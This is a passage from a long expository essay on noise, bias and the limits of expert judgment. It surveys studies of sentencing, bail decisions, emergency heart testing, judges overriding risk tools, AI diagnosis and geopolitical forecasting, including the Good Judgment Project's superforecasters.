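For a question with one right answer, a noise audit therefore gives a lower bound on headroom without any data on outcomes. The judges' mean squared error must exceed the best attainable by at least noise², which is 36 in the example. Their actual headroom is 40, because they are also biased. An audit cannot detect bias or any mistake that all the judges make about a particular kind of case.

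### When disagreement is not error

The lower bound does not hold if the judges have different goals. Prospect's reviewer points out that the book presents the error equation as central to its argument, then concedes that the equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, which have no true value to compare with. Choosing a criminal sentence is largely an evaluative judgment.

Clancy and colleagues also asked judges for the main goal of each sentence. In most cases, no goal had majority support. One case concerned a young adult with a long criminal record who had led a fraud involving less than $1,000. The judges divided almost evenly among deterring others, deterring the offender, rehabilitation, keeping the offender off the streets, and retribution, with each goal chosen by between 16% and 24% of them. Two judges who agreed on the offender's chance of committing another crime could still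 choose very different sentences because their goals differed.

Doctors' decisions can differ for similar reasons. One study in Dlugos and colleagues' review found that some intensive care doctors consistently ordered more interventions than others, regardless of the patient's prognosis or the benefit they expected. They disagreed about when to treat, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how well they could predict.

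Doherty and colleagues object to counting stable pattern noise as noise. They call it a judge's policy, which reflects the judge's goals, values, training and experience, and they think differences between policies often represent "honest differences of opinion". Kahneman (2022) replied by email that the book was about organisations whose members are expected to speak with a single voice. He agreed that what the book calls pattern noise is part of what Doherty and colleagues call policy. He wrote that the distinction belonged in the professional discussion, but that he and his co-authors had been unable to cover it in a book for general readers.

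*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, argues that defining noise as unwanted avoids the question of which differences are undesirable, such as why a lenient judge should count as noisy and an average one should not. Kahneman's reply to Doherty and colleagues is a good answer where fairness is the issue, because a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge is available, but it does not show that the average sentence is right. In a letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Understanding Noise in Human Judgments*, a psychologist observes that common minimum sentences may have made punishment more equal, but they also filled the prisons.

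Experts who weigh the evidence in the same way can still disagree, because each may apply that policy inconsistently. Doherty and colleagues give an approximate formula for the correlation between two people's judgments, which multiplies the similarity of their policies by each person's consistency. If two experts have identical policies but each applies them with a consistency of 0.7, their judgments correlate at only 1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

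Investigators at the US agency that regulates trucking companies had been setting different fines for identical violations. In 2005, facilitators had them judge the same cases independently, as in a noise audit, and then showed each investigator how heavily he or she had weighted factors such as culpability and past conduct. The investigators had not known that their weights differed. After discussion and field tests, they agreed on a common formula, which the agency distributed to all its investigators. The formula made fines more consistent, but nobody could measure whether it made them more accurate, because a fine has no true value.

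Prospect's reviewer also objects that the error equation gives equal weight to errors in both directions. For a lift, overestimating the safe load is far worse than underestimating it. Suppose the true limit is 1,000 kilograms and two engineers estimate 900 and 1,300. If each sets the limit for one lift, one lift is unsafe, but if they use their average of 1,100 for both, both are unsafe. This is a good reason to consider the consequences of errors before adopting an average, but a safety margin solves the problem better than disagreement does. Subtracting 150 kilograms from the average makes both lifts safe, while subtracting it from each engineer's estimate still leaves one limit too high, at 1,150.

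Kahneman acknowledged to Frueh that the book was "premature" and that researchers had not yet tested many of its remedies. He also accepted that rules intended to reduce noise could demoralise people. In response to the worry about creativity, he said organisations should seek different views while making a decision, even if they want the final decision to be uniform.

### When agreement is not accuracy

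Judgments can have little noise and still have a large bias. If every parole officer puts a prisoner's risk at 30% and the true rate for such prisoners is 10%, an audit will find no noise, and averaging more officers' forecasts will not make them more accurate. People may agree only because they trained in the same place or learned from the same mistaken textbook.

AI models tend to disagree with one another less than people do, but their agreement is not strong evidence that they are right, because models that learned from much of the same text may share its errors. *Generative Gap Filling* found much more disagreement among people than among models, even when the models came from different families and the researchers varied the settings and prompts. According to NTU's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, language models often match human accuracy without human noise, but they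 can react more sharply than people to small changes in a situation.

Kahneman lists freedom from noise as a major advantage of algorithms, because they always give the same answer to the same problem. The Michigan review responds that this is true of hand-written rules, but that machine-learning models may amplify some kinds of noise. Two models trained on different examples can disagree about the same case, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. An article in the National Law Review describes this variation in legal work as random, whereas human inconsistency tends to have identifiable physical and psychological causes.

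Disagreement among people can also distort comparisons between people and machines, because both are often scored against human judgments. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found substantial noise in the labels of two tests of common sense. This noise changed the measured performance of both people and ChatGPT, often by a statistically significant amount.

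## What judges and doctors know that models do not

Most of the comparisons so far tested experts on a written file. A judge setting bail or a doctor in an emergency department may also see the person, and may notice something like Meehl's broken leg that no database records. If such observations improve predictions, experts are more accurate than comparisons on equal information suggest, but the best attainable accuracy is also higher, because it would draw on the same observations. Researchers can check this using real decisions, but these are hard to interpret. A judge who releases a defendant whom a model rates as risky may know something the model lacks, may care about something besides the risk, or may be wrong.

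### Bail and selective labels

Soon after an arrest, American judges decide whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment tools to inform such decisions. Comparing a judge with a tool is difficult because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

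Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. In court, the judge learns that 60 of them have relatives who will make sure they return, and 10% of this group would miss their court date. The other 40 have no such relatives, and 50% would miss it. The judge releases the 60 and jails the 40. A model trained on the released defendants will estimate a 10% risk for everyone with that file, although the true average is 26%. Jailing the 40 will then look needlessly harsh, because the files omit what the judge learned in court.

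Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, addressed this problem using records from New York City. Judges there differ in leniency but see similar defendants, because the court's schedule assigns cases more or less at random. The records cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, count 758,027 cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant.

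In a simplified example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers know which of the lenient judges' 90 came to court, so they start with that group and use an algorithm to choose the ten with the highest predicted risk for jail. That leaves 80 released, the same number as under the strict judges. The strict judges chose whom to jail after seeing everyone in court, while the algorithm used only the file. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 miss court than of the strict judges' 80, whatever the strict judges learned from seeing defendants did not make up for their poorer use of the file.

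In one simulation, the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people as the judges did, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York judges were supposed to predict. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges, because an algorithm choosing among all defendants would release some whom the judges jailed, and the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved.

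The judges might also have accepted more missed court dates to prevent violence or to treat racial groups more equally, but neither aim explains why they did worse. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and narrow racial disparities at the same time.

### Mistakes that private knowledge cannot excuse

Judges may differ in their aims and in what they know. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out that Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges, and so assumed that the judges shared the same aims and private information. Rambachan proves that without some assumptions of this kind, nobody can show that a judge predicts badly. If judges may care about every fact in the file, or if jailed defendants might have behaved in any way at all if released, any pattern of decisions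 is consistent with accurate predictions.

Rambachan's test allows judges to have different aims and any private information. It assumes only that some facts, such as earlier missed court dates, matter to judges purely as evidence of risk. It also uses lenient judges' cases to set a limit on how badly jailed defendants could have behaved if released.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 low-risk defendants, and nine of them miss court. Even if all ten jailed defendants would have missed it too, the total would be only 19 in 100. A strict judge with 100 similar defendants releases 60, of whom four miss court, and jails 40. At most 15 of those 40 (19 minus four), or 37.5%, would have missed court. Suppose the strict judge also releases some higher-risk defendants of the same race and age, and 45% of them miss court. The judge has then jailed people who were less likely to miss court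 than these defendants. No private information can justify this, because a judge with good information would have done the reverse.

Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, at least 5,000 each. When the test allowed judges to treat defendants differently by race and age, 48% of the judges failed it. After a correction for false alarms from testing many judges, 20% still failed. All the largest errors concerned defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. The judges did not distinguish sharply enough between defendants who were very likely to return to court and those who were very unlikely to.

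The 20% is a lower bound, because a judge can predict poorly and still pass such a generous test. A judge with another aim can also fail the test without making a prediction error. For example, a judge may release single parents because jail would harm their children, and single parents may miss more court dates because they have nobody to look after the children. If the file does not record family circumstances, the judge will appear to underestimate the risk.

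Using a statistical rule to replace only the decisions where the judges made these errors did at least as well as the judges, and up to 20% better, on Rambachan's measure of social welfare. Replacing all their decisions made outcomes up to 25% worse under some assumptions about the harm of jailing people unnecessarily. The judges may therefore have known something useful about defendants of medium risk. Part of the loss may also come from the welfare measure, which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions about behaviour that nobody observed.

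### Testing for heart attacks

Selective labels are less of a problem in medicine, because an illness that doctors miss may become apparent later. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) examined 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors had to decide which patients to test for a blocked artery in the heart. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict the test's result from 16,405 recorded facts available when the patient arrived, then checked its predictions on other patients.

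Doctors tested many people who had little to gain. Among tested patients, 1% of the tenth with the lowest predicted risk turned out to need treatment, compared with 55% of the tenth with the highest. Of all the tests, 62% cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, a common limit for judging whether a test is worth its cost. Selective labels do not affect this result, since all of these patients had the test. But doctors may over-test even when they predict risk well, because they earn money from tests or fear a missed heart attack much more than a wasted test.

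Neither motive explains why doctors also left high-risk patients untested. In the group with the highest predicted risk, they tested only 38%. Here the doctors did have useful private knowledge. If the model's predictions were right, testing the remaining high-risk patients would find 2,738 more blockages, about ten times as many as doctors had found in the same sample, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider implausible. For some patients, they could add the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity that doctors had seen but that was missing from the model's data. This lowered the predicted risk of every untested patient whom the model had rated highest.

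The researchers therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients. Guidelines recommend considering a test when the chance of a serious heart problem or death within 30 days is at least 2%. Among untested patients in the top two of the model's ten risk groups, 8.3% had such an event. Doctors who saw the danger but thought a patient too frail for treatment would at least have ordered an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless. Among high-risk untested patients who did not get one, 4.3% still had a serious event.

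Chance differences between shifts provide more direct evidence. Some shifts tested more patients than others, and patients could not choose which staff they met. On average, arriving during a shift that tested more made no detectable difference to health, but for the patients at highest risk it reduced deaths over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. Doctors were therefore missing some treatable blockages, although the number is uncertain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's estimates of how many extra tests would be worthwhile range from 16% to almost 100% of the number doctors already performed.

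The doctors' errors differed from those in the older studies, where simple sums predicted better than experts. The model that best imitated the doctors' decisions used 49 facts, while the model that best predicted blockages used 224. The doctors weighted the 49 facts fairly well but neglected many minor ones that were important together. They also gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. A short checklist would not correct this, because the doctors' own rule was already too simple. The best attainable accuracy must be higher than either the doctors or the main model achieved, since the doctors had electrocardiograms that the model lacked and the model used facts that the doctors overlooked.

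### Judges who overrule a risk score

The New York study compared an algorithm with judges who had not seen its predictions. Many courts instead show judges a risk score and let them overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who overruled the tool in 18% of 37,855 cases. They jailed 12% of the defendants the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

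A judge may overrule the tool just to release more or fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. The judge had jailed some of these people, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone.

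"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" estimates that 90% of the bail judges in its sample did worse than a risk-prediction tool when they overruled its recommendations. On average, overruling the tool raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule.

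If the city had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or been arrested again. Among the 83% who were released, the rate was 15.9%. Taken literally, these figures imply that the jailed defendants would have had a rate of about 9%, so the judges jailed the safer group. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, so the two groups may have been equally risky. Even then, the judges would have done no better than a lottery at choosing whom to jail.

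The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. This is the most direct evidence that a judge's extra knowledge can improve on a formula, but the 10% figure is uncertain, with a standard error of six percentage points. Only 5% of the judges beat a more sophisticated machine-learning model. Differences between judges did persist. If a judge's estimated misconduct rate was one point higher than the tool's in the first cases, it was on average 0.69 points higher in later cases.

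To find what distinguished the better judges, Angelova and colleagues then fitted a model to each group's decisions, much like the copies of experts in the lens studies, using only the facts available to the tool. The two copies performed almost identically, so both groups used those facts in much the same way. But the better judges outperformed their copy, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. Some of this contrast is inevitable because the researchers had sorted the judges by their results, but it suggests that the gap between the groups came from how they used information that the tool left out.

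The worse judges were less willing to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, which did predict it. They also overreacted to learning that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, cutting their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges did not change theirs. In a survey, the better judges put more weight than the worse judges on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less on demographic factors such as race.

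These judges had little opportunity to learn anything in person. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The study is therefore better evidence of how judges use extra details in a report than of what they could learn by questioning a defendant.

### Other aims in the courtroom

The city's law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes it easier to call a poor prediction a mistake. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the worse judges were concentrating on the most harmful offences. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the tool. Results were similar when they counted only missed court dates or only new violent crimes.

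Judges do respond to other pressures, though. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to jail a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The defendants had presumably not become more dangerous in those few weeks, so the judges were probably protecting themselves from criticism.

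A lenient recommendation from an algorithm can also make judges more lenient, probably because they expect less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations and found that lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. McKay notes in *Who decides?* (2025) that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same, so the judges were not just learning more about the defendants.

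Some critics object to predicting risk at all. Julia Dressel, who tested the commercial risk tool COMPAS, told Yale Scientific that pretrial decisions should not depend on a person's risk, because nobody should lose their liberty before a fair trial. A judge who shares this view will score badly in all of these studies, even if none of the judge's predictions are wrong.

### Overrides in other fields

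Probation officers and other assessors can often change the risk level that a tool assigns to an offender. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) found 21 studies of such changes, covering eight tools. Where the studies analysed the changed cases separately, the tools' original ratings had an AUC of 0.674, and the changed ratings had 0.593.

The assessors therefore made the ratings less accurate in the cases where they thought they knew better. Part of the decline may not be their fault, because closer supervision may have prevented some of the offences they predicted, as in the older studies of violence. They may also raise a rating because the original crime was serious, even if they do not expect another one.

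Angelova and colleagues describe similar results outside criminal justice. Managers who often overruled a hiring test made worse hires. Most departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by how patients responded to treatment. In another study, however, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medicines. They may have known when a guideline did not suit them, but the study does not establish this.

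### Lay people and COMPAS

A tool can be poor even if people often make its predictions worse. In Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's 2018 experiment, lay volunteers saw only a few facts about each defendant. COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly about 65% of the time, and the pooled answers of 20 volunteers were correct about 67% of the time. A formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well. The result is better evidence that COMPAS gained little from its extra information than that ordinary people have special insight.

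Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues, whose 2020 study showed how much the volunteers depended on feedback, got nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets. Algorithms also did better when both had more risk factors to use, which suggests that people had trouble using the additional information. Differences in aims cannot explain these results, because the volunteers only had to make predictions. The volunteers also never met the defendants, so the experiments do not test what a judge might learn in court.

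### Combining people and AI

A person and a model that know different things should be able to do better together than either does alone, but the person has to recognise when the model is wrong. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested this with professional radiologists in a 2023 study. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, showing the radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not make them correct more often on average unless they also received contextual information about the patient.

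*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. It outperformed the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, but not when the AI was more accurate. This fits the bail results, in which the tool was usually more accurate and most judges lost accuracy by overruling it.

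People's knowledge can raise the attainable accuracy even when their changes to a model's answers lower accuracy on average. Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor corrects ten of its 20 errors but also changes 15 of its correct answers to wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 75%. A method that kept the ten corrections and rejected the 15 harmful changes would reach 90%.

### Diagnosis by AI and by physicians

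Recent language models can read an account of a patient and propose a diagnosis, so researchers no longer need to reduce the case to a list of numbers. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a step-by-step test. Doctors and AI systems began each case with a short description and had to ask questions and order medical tests. Microsoft's system reached the right diagnosis in about 80% of cases, compared with an average of 20% for experienced American and British physicians.

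This gap is larger than the difference in ordinary practice. The journal publishes such cases because they are unusual, and most would normally go to a specialist, but the physicians were generalists. They also worked without colleagues, reference books or internet searches. Their task differed from their usual work, in which doctors often try to rule out the most dangerous conditions and start treatment before they know the exact diagnosis.

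Peter Brodeur and colleagues used more realistic information in *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, which they first released in 2024 and later expanded. They gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians the records of real patients from a Boston emergency department, as those records stood at several points during each visit. At the first point, just after a nurse had assessed the patient, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in about two thirds of cases, while the physicians did so in roughly half. The gap narrowed as test results were added to the records. Much stronger models have since replaced o1.

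The physicians in Boston read about patients they could not examine, so they and the model again had the same information. The model also depended on staff who had seen the patients and decided what to write down. In older studies of intensive care, physicians who could examine their own patients predicted survival better than scoring systems did. Those systems used far less information than a language model can, so the result may not hold today.

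Models used in hospitals can also be much less accurate than those in published comparisons. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alarms for 18% of all hospitalised patients, so a doctor would have had good reason to ignore most of its alarms.

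## How far training and selection can raise forecasting accuracy

Forecasters of world events rarely have thousands of similar cases from which to build a formula, so people still make most of these forecasts. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, give the example of the Syrian civil war, which an intelligence analyst can compare only with a few rather different wars. Researchers have therefore looked for room for improvement by measuring how much more accurate people become when they receive training, work in teams or pool their forecasts, and how far the best people outperform the rest.

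### Tetlock's experts and the dart-throwing chimp

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next. He began collecting forecasts that he could later check against events. By 2003 he had roughly 28,000 of them, from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as an increase, a decrease or no change, and the experts gave a probability for each. Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

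In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) repeats the popular summary that the specialists were barely better than dart-throwing chimps. The chimp stands for a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability. Kokotajlo (2019) is harsher in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, writing that many of the experts did worse than chance and that all of them did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a country's recent trend would continue.

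An expert who knows something about the outcome can still score worse than someone who gives every outcome the same probability. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and a forecaster always gives one of them a 90% chance but is right only 60% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, because overconfidence adds more error than the knowledge removes. Tetlock therefore scored calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match the frequency of events, and discrimination is how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that do not.

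The summary also leaves out differences among the experts. Tetlock called the least accurate "hedgehogs", because they explained events with one big idea and were sure of their conclusions. The "foxes" drew on many small ideas, doubted their ability to predict, and did better. The amateurs who tied with the specialists were mostly experts forecasting outside their own fields, and undergraduates with a short briefing did clearly worse. Some knowledge of politics therefore helped, although specialising further did not.

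Formal statistical models beat all the human forecasters in Tetlock's study on discrimination as well as calibration, so their advantage did not come only from cautious forecasts. The past record contained information that helped to predict the outcomes, and the experts had failed to use it. This is evidence against the conclusion Kahneman and Klein drew from the tie, that long-term political forecasting is impossible.

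### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament between five university groups. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. A typical question from 2011 was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of December. Forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed and then received Brier scores, which gave them the clear feedback that political experts usually lack.

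*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years. The 199 questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. Volunteers needed a university degree and had to complete about two hours of tests, so they were already an unusual group. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned some of them to about 45 minutes of training in starting from how often similar events had happened, averaging any estimates they could find, and guarding against overconfidence. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see how others had forecast, or to discuss the questions in an online team.

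After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, the first 60 superforecasters, in five teams of 12. The table gives the second year's Brier scores for forecasts made at different stages of questions that stayed open for at least a month. These scores are half the published ones, which use Brier's original scale.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
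| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, training reduced error by 8% among people working alone, and working in a team reduced error by 18%. Compared with people who had neither, people with both had 28% less error and superforecasters had 51% less. Over the whole tournament, training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each year, a large improvement from less than an hour of instruction. Some of the second year's "untrained" forecasters had received a different kind of training the year before, so the effect of training may be larger than the table shows.

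The effects of training and teams were estimated through random assignment, but the superforecasters' advantage was not. Superforecasters were already good, and they then got talented teammates, a flattering title and a reason to work harder. They made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions each, compared with 61. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that how often people updated their forecasts was the best single behavioural predictor of their accuracy. Some of the superforecasters' apparent talent may therefore be the result of spending more time reading the news.

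Luck explains little of the superforecasters' success. If they had only been lucky in the first year, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports no such fall two years in a row. Kokotajlo adds that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between all forecasters' accuracy in successive years was 0.65. At that correlation, people two standard deviations better than average in one year should be only about 1.3 better in the next. The elite teams and the extra effort probably made up the difference, so luck may still have played a part in who was selected, even though the group's average held steady.

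In *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), the better forecasters among 743 participants scored higher on tests of reasoning, knew more about politics, and were more willing to consider evidence against their own opinions. A model combining these traits with training, teamwork and effort correlated at 0.64 with accuracy and accounted for about 41% of the variance in accuracy between people.

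Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported in their book *Superforecasting* (2015) that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other people were 100 days ahead. This is strong evidence that the others could have been more accurate. A forecaster with 100 days to go could have read everything available 200 days earlier, plus all the news since. If both groups were forecasting similar questions, the ordinary forecasters had more information and still predicted less well. Kokotajlo cautions that the comparison might come out differently for other subjects. A skilled weather forecaster looking 30 days ahead would certainly do worse than a novice looking ten minutes ahead.

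### Weighting forecasts and pushing them towards the extremes

The project's official entries combined many people's forecasts. The researchers began with simple averages, then gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Finally they moved the combined forecast away from 50%, a step called extremising. With equal weights, the formula was

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(*a*/*n*),

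where *n* is the number of forecasters and the researchers estimated *a* from earlier results. A probability of 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. If everyone says 70% and *a* is 1, the combined forecast is also 70%. If *a* is 2.6, it becomes 90%.

A combined forecast can reasonably be more confident than any of the individual forecasts, because the forecasters may know different things. Suppose an event has a 50% probability, and two forecasters each find an independent clue that raises it to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both clues would multiply the odds, 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4, and say 84%. Setting *a* to 2 gives this answer. If both forecasters had found the same clue, 70% would be right and *a* should be 1.

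An accuracy gain from extremising a crowd's forecast therefore suggests that each member lacked information that others had. In this tournament most of the clues were public, so one person with enough time could have found and combined them. The gain doesn't prove that members lacked information, because extremising also corrects a bias that random error causes in the average. If the evidence supports a probability of 2%, an error can lower someone's forecast by only two percentage points but can raise it by many more, so the average is too high.

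The amount of extremising that worked best in each part of the project supports the first explanation. Mellers and colleagues (2023) report that large crowds of people working alone needed the most. Teams needed less because their members had already shared what they knew. Teams of superforecasters needed none, but that result also fits the second explanation, since superforecasters are less prone to random error.

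The full method beat a simple average of forecasts from a control group by as much as 60%. The project's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because the status quo held on about 80% of the yes-or-no questions that later researchers analysed.

### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divided forecasters' errors into three parts to explain why some forecasters were more accurate. In their example, someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. With no other information, the right answer is 25%, which has an average Brier score of 0.19.

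A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. This information improves the average score to 0.125. Another forecaster wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and always says 36%. This bias worsens the score slightly, to 0.20. A third hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first toss of the game, and also says either 0% or 50%. This noise worsens the score to 0.25. The first and third forecasters' answers vary by the same amount, but only the first forecaster's variation is related to the outcome.

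In the model, all the signals relevant to a real event, past and future, add up to a total, *Z*\*, with a variance of 1. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster has an imperfect impression, *Z*, of this total.

- Bias is the average of *Z* minus the average of *Z*\*.
- Information is the covariance of *Z* with *Z*\*, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is omniscience.
- Noise is the rest of the variance in *Z*.

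Satopää and colleagues compared untrained individuals with superforecasters on 140 questions, 30 days before each was settled, and calculated how much each component contributed to the difference between the groups. The effect of reducing noise depends on how much bias there is, and vice versa, so they averaged the results over every order in which the three changes could happen.

| Component | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Reduction in expected error |
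|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% |

Lower noise accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, lower bias for about a third, and better information for about a sixth. The untrained forecasters were biased toward expecting too much change. Training reduced noise and little else, although its designers had meant it to correct biases. Satopää and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters' advantage comes more from discipline than from unusually clever interpretation of the news.

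The untrained individuals had a Brier score of 0.19, and the superforecasters had a score of 0.08. Someone who knew only that the status quo changed in 20% of the questions, and forecast 20% for every one, would have scored 0.16. The untrained volunteers were less accurate than that, much as Tetlock's experts had been less accurate than simple rules. A real forecaster could not have known the exact rate in advance, but any constant forecast between about 5% and 35% would have been more accurate than the untrained volunteers.

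The shares are less certain than the difference in scores. The three reductions add up to 47%, but the actual error fell by 58%, so the model does not reproduce the results exactly. It also counts overconfidence as noise, because random variation makes forecasts too extreme. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that systematic patterns missing from their model could also be counted as noise.

Averaging offers a rough test of whether superforecasters differ from ordinary forecasters only in being less noisy. If that were the only difference, large crowds of each should be about equally accurate, since averaging removes most noise. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cites a 2021 analysis by Karvetski in which the superforecasters' combined forecasts had an error score of 0.146 and the ordinary forecasters' had 0.195. The superforecasters' error was 25% lower, which suggests that bias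 and information matter too. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues later found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex methods also draw more information from the crowd.

In the last ten days before a question was settled, even the superforecasters made an avoidable mistake. They moved their forecasts too close to 0% and became more biased than ordinary trained teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect the superforecasters were competing for rank. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% will score slightly better 95% of the time and worse only when the event happens. This worsens the average score by only about 0.002 Brier points, so correcting the habit would not have raised their accuracy much.

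### Did superforecasters beat analysts with classified information?

A well-known claim is that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. Sotala's preprint repeats a version of it, and *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) still credits the Good Judgment Project with beating analysts who had classified access. If the strongest version were true, the analysts could have been much more accurate than they were, since they had the public information as well as the classified material.

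The claim became famous through a Washington Post column of 1 November 2013, in which David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. People usually cite a later study for it, by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues, which covers 139 questions from the autumn of 2013 to the summer of 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, point out that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when the column appeared. They do not know what data Ignatius had seen.

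Goldstein's team found that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the prices in a prediction market where intelligence analysts traded on a classified network. But this method polled thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as a few dozen superforecasters, weighted their forecasts, and moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. The study had no separate group of superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

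*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by Misha Yagudin and colleagues at the consultancy Arb (2022), attributes part of the gap in Goldstein's results to how each side combined its forecasts. When the project's volunteers traded in their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts' market, but a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it. Yagudin and colleagues at first repeated the claim about superforecasters, then corrected it after readers objected.

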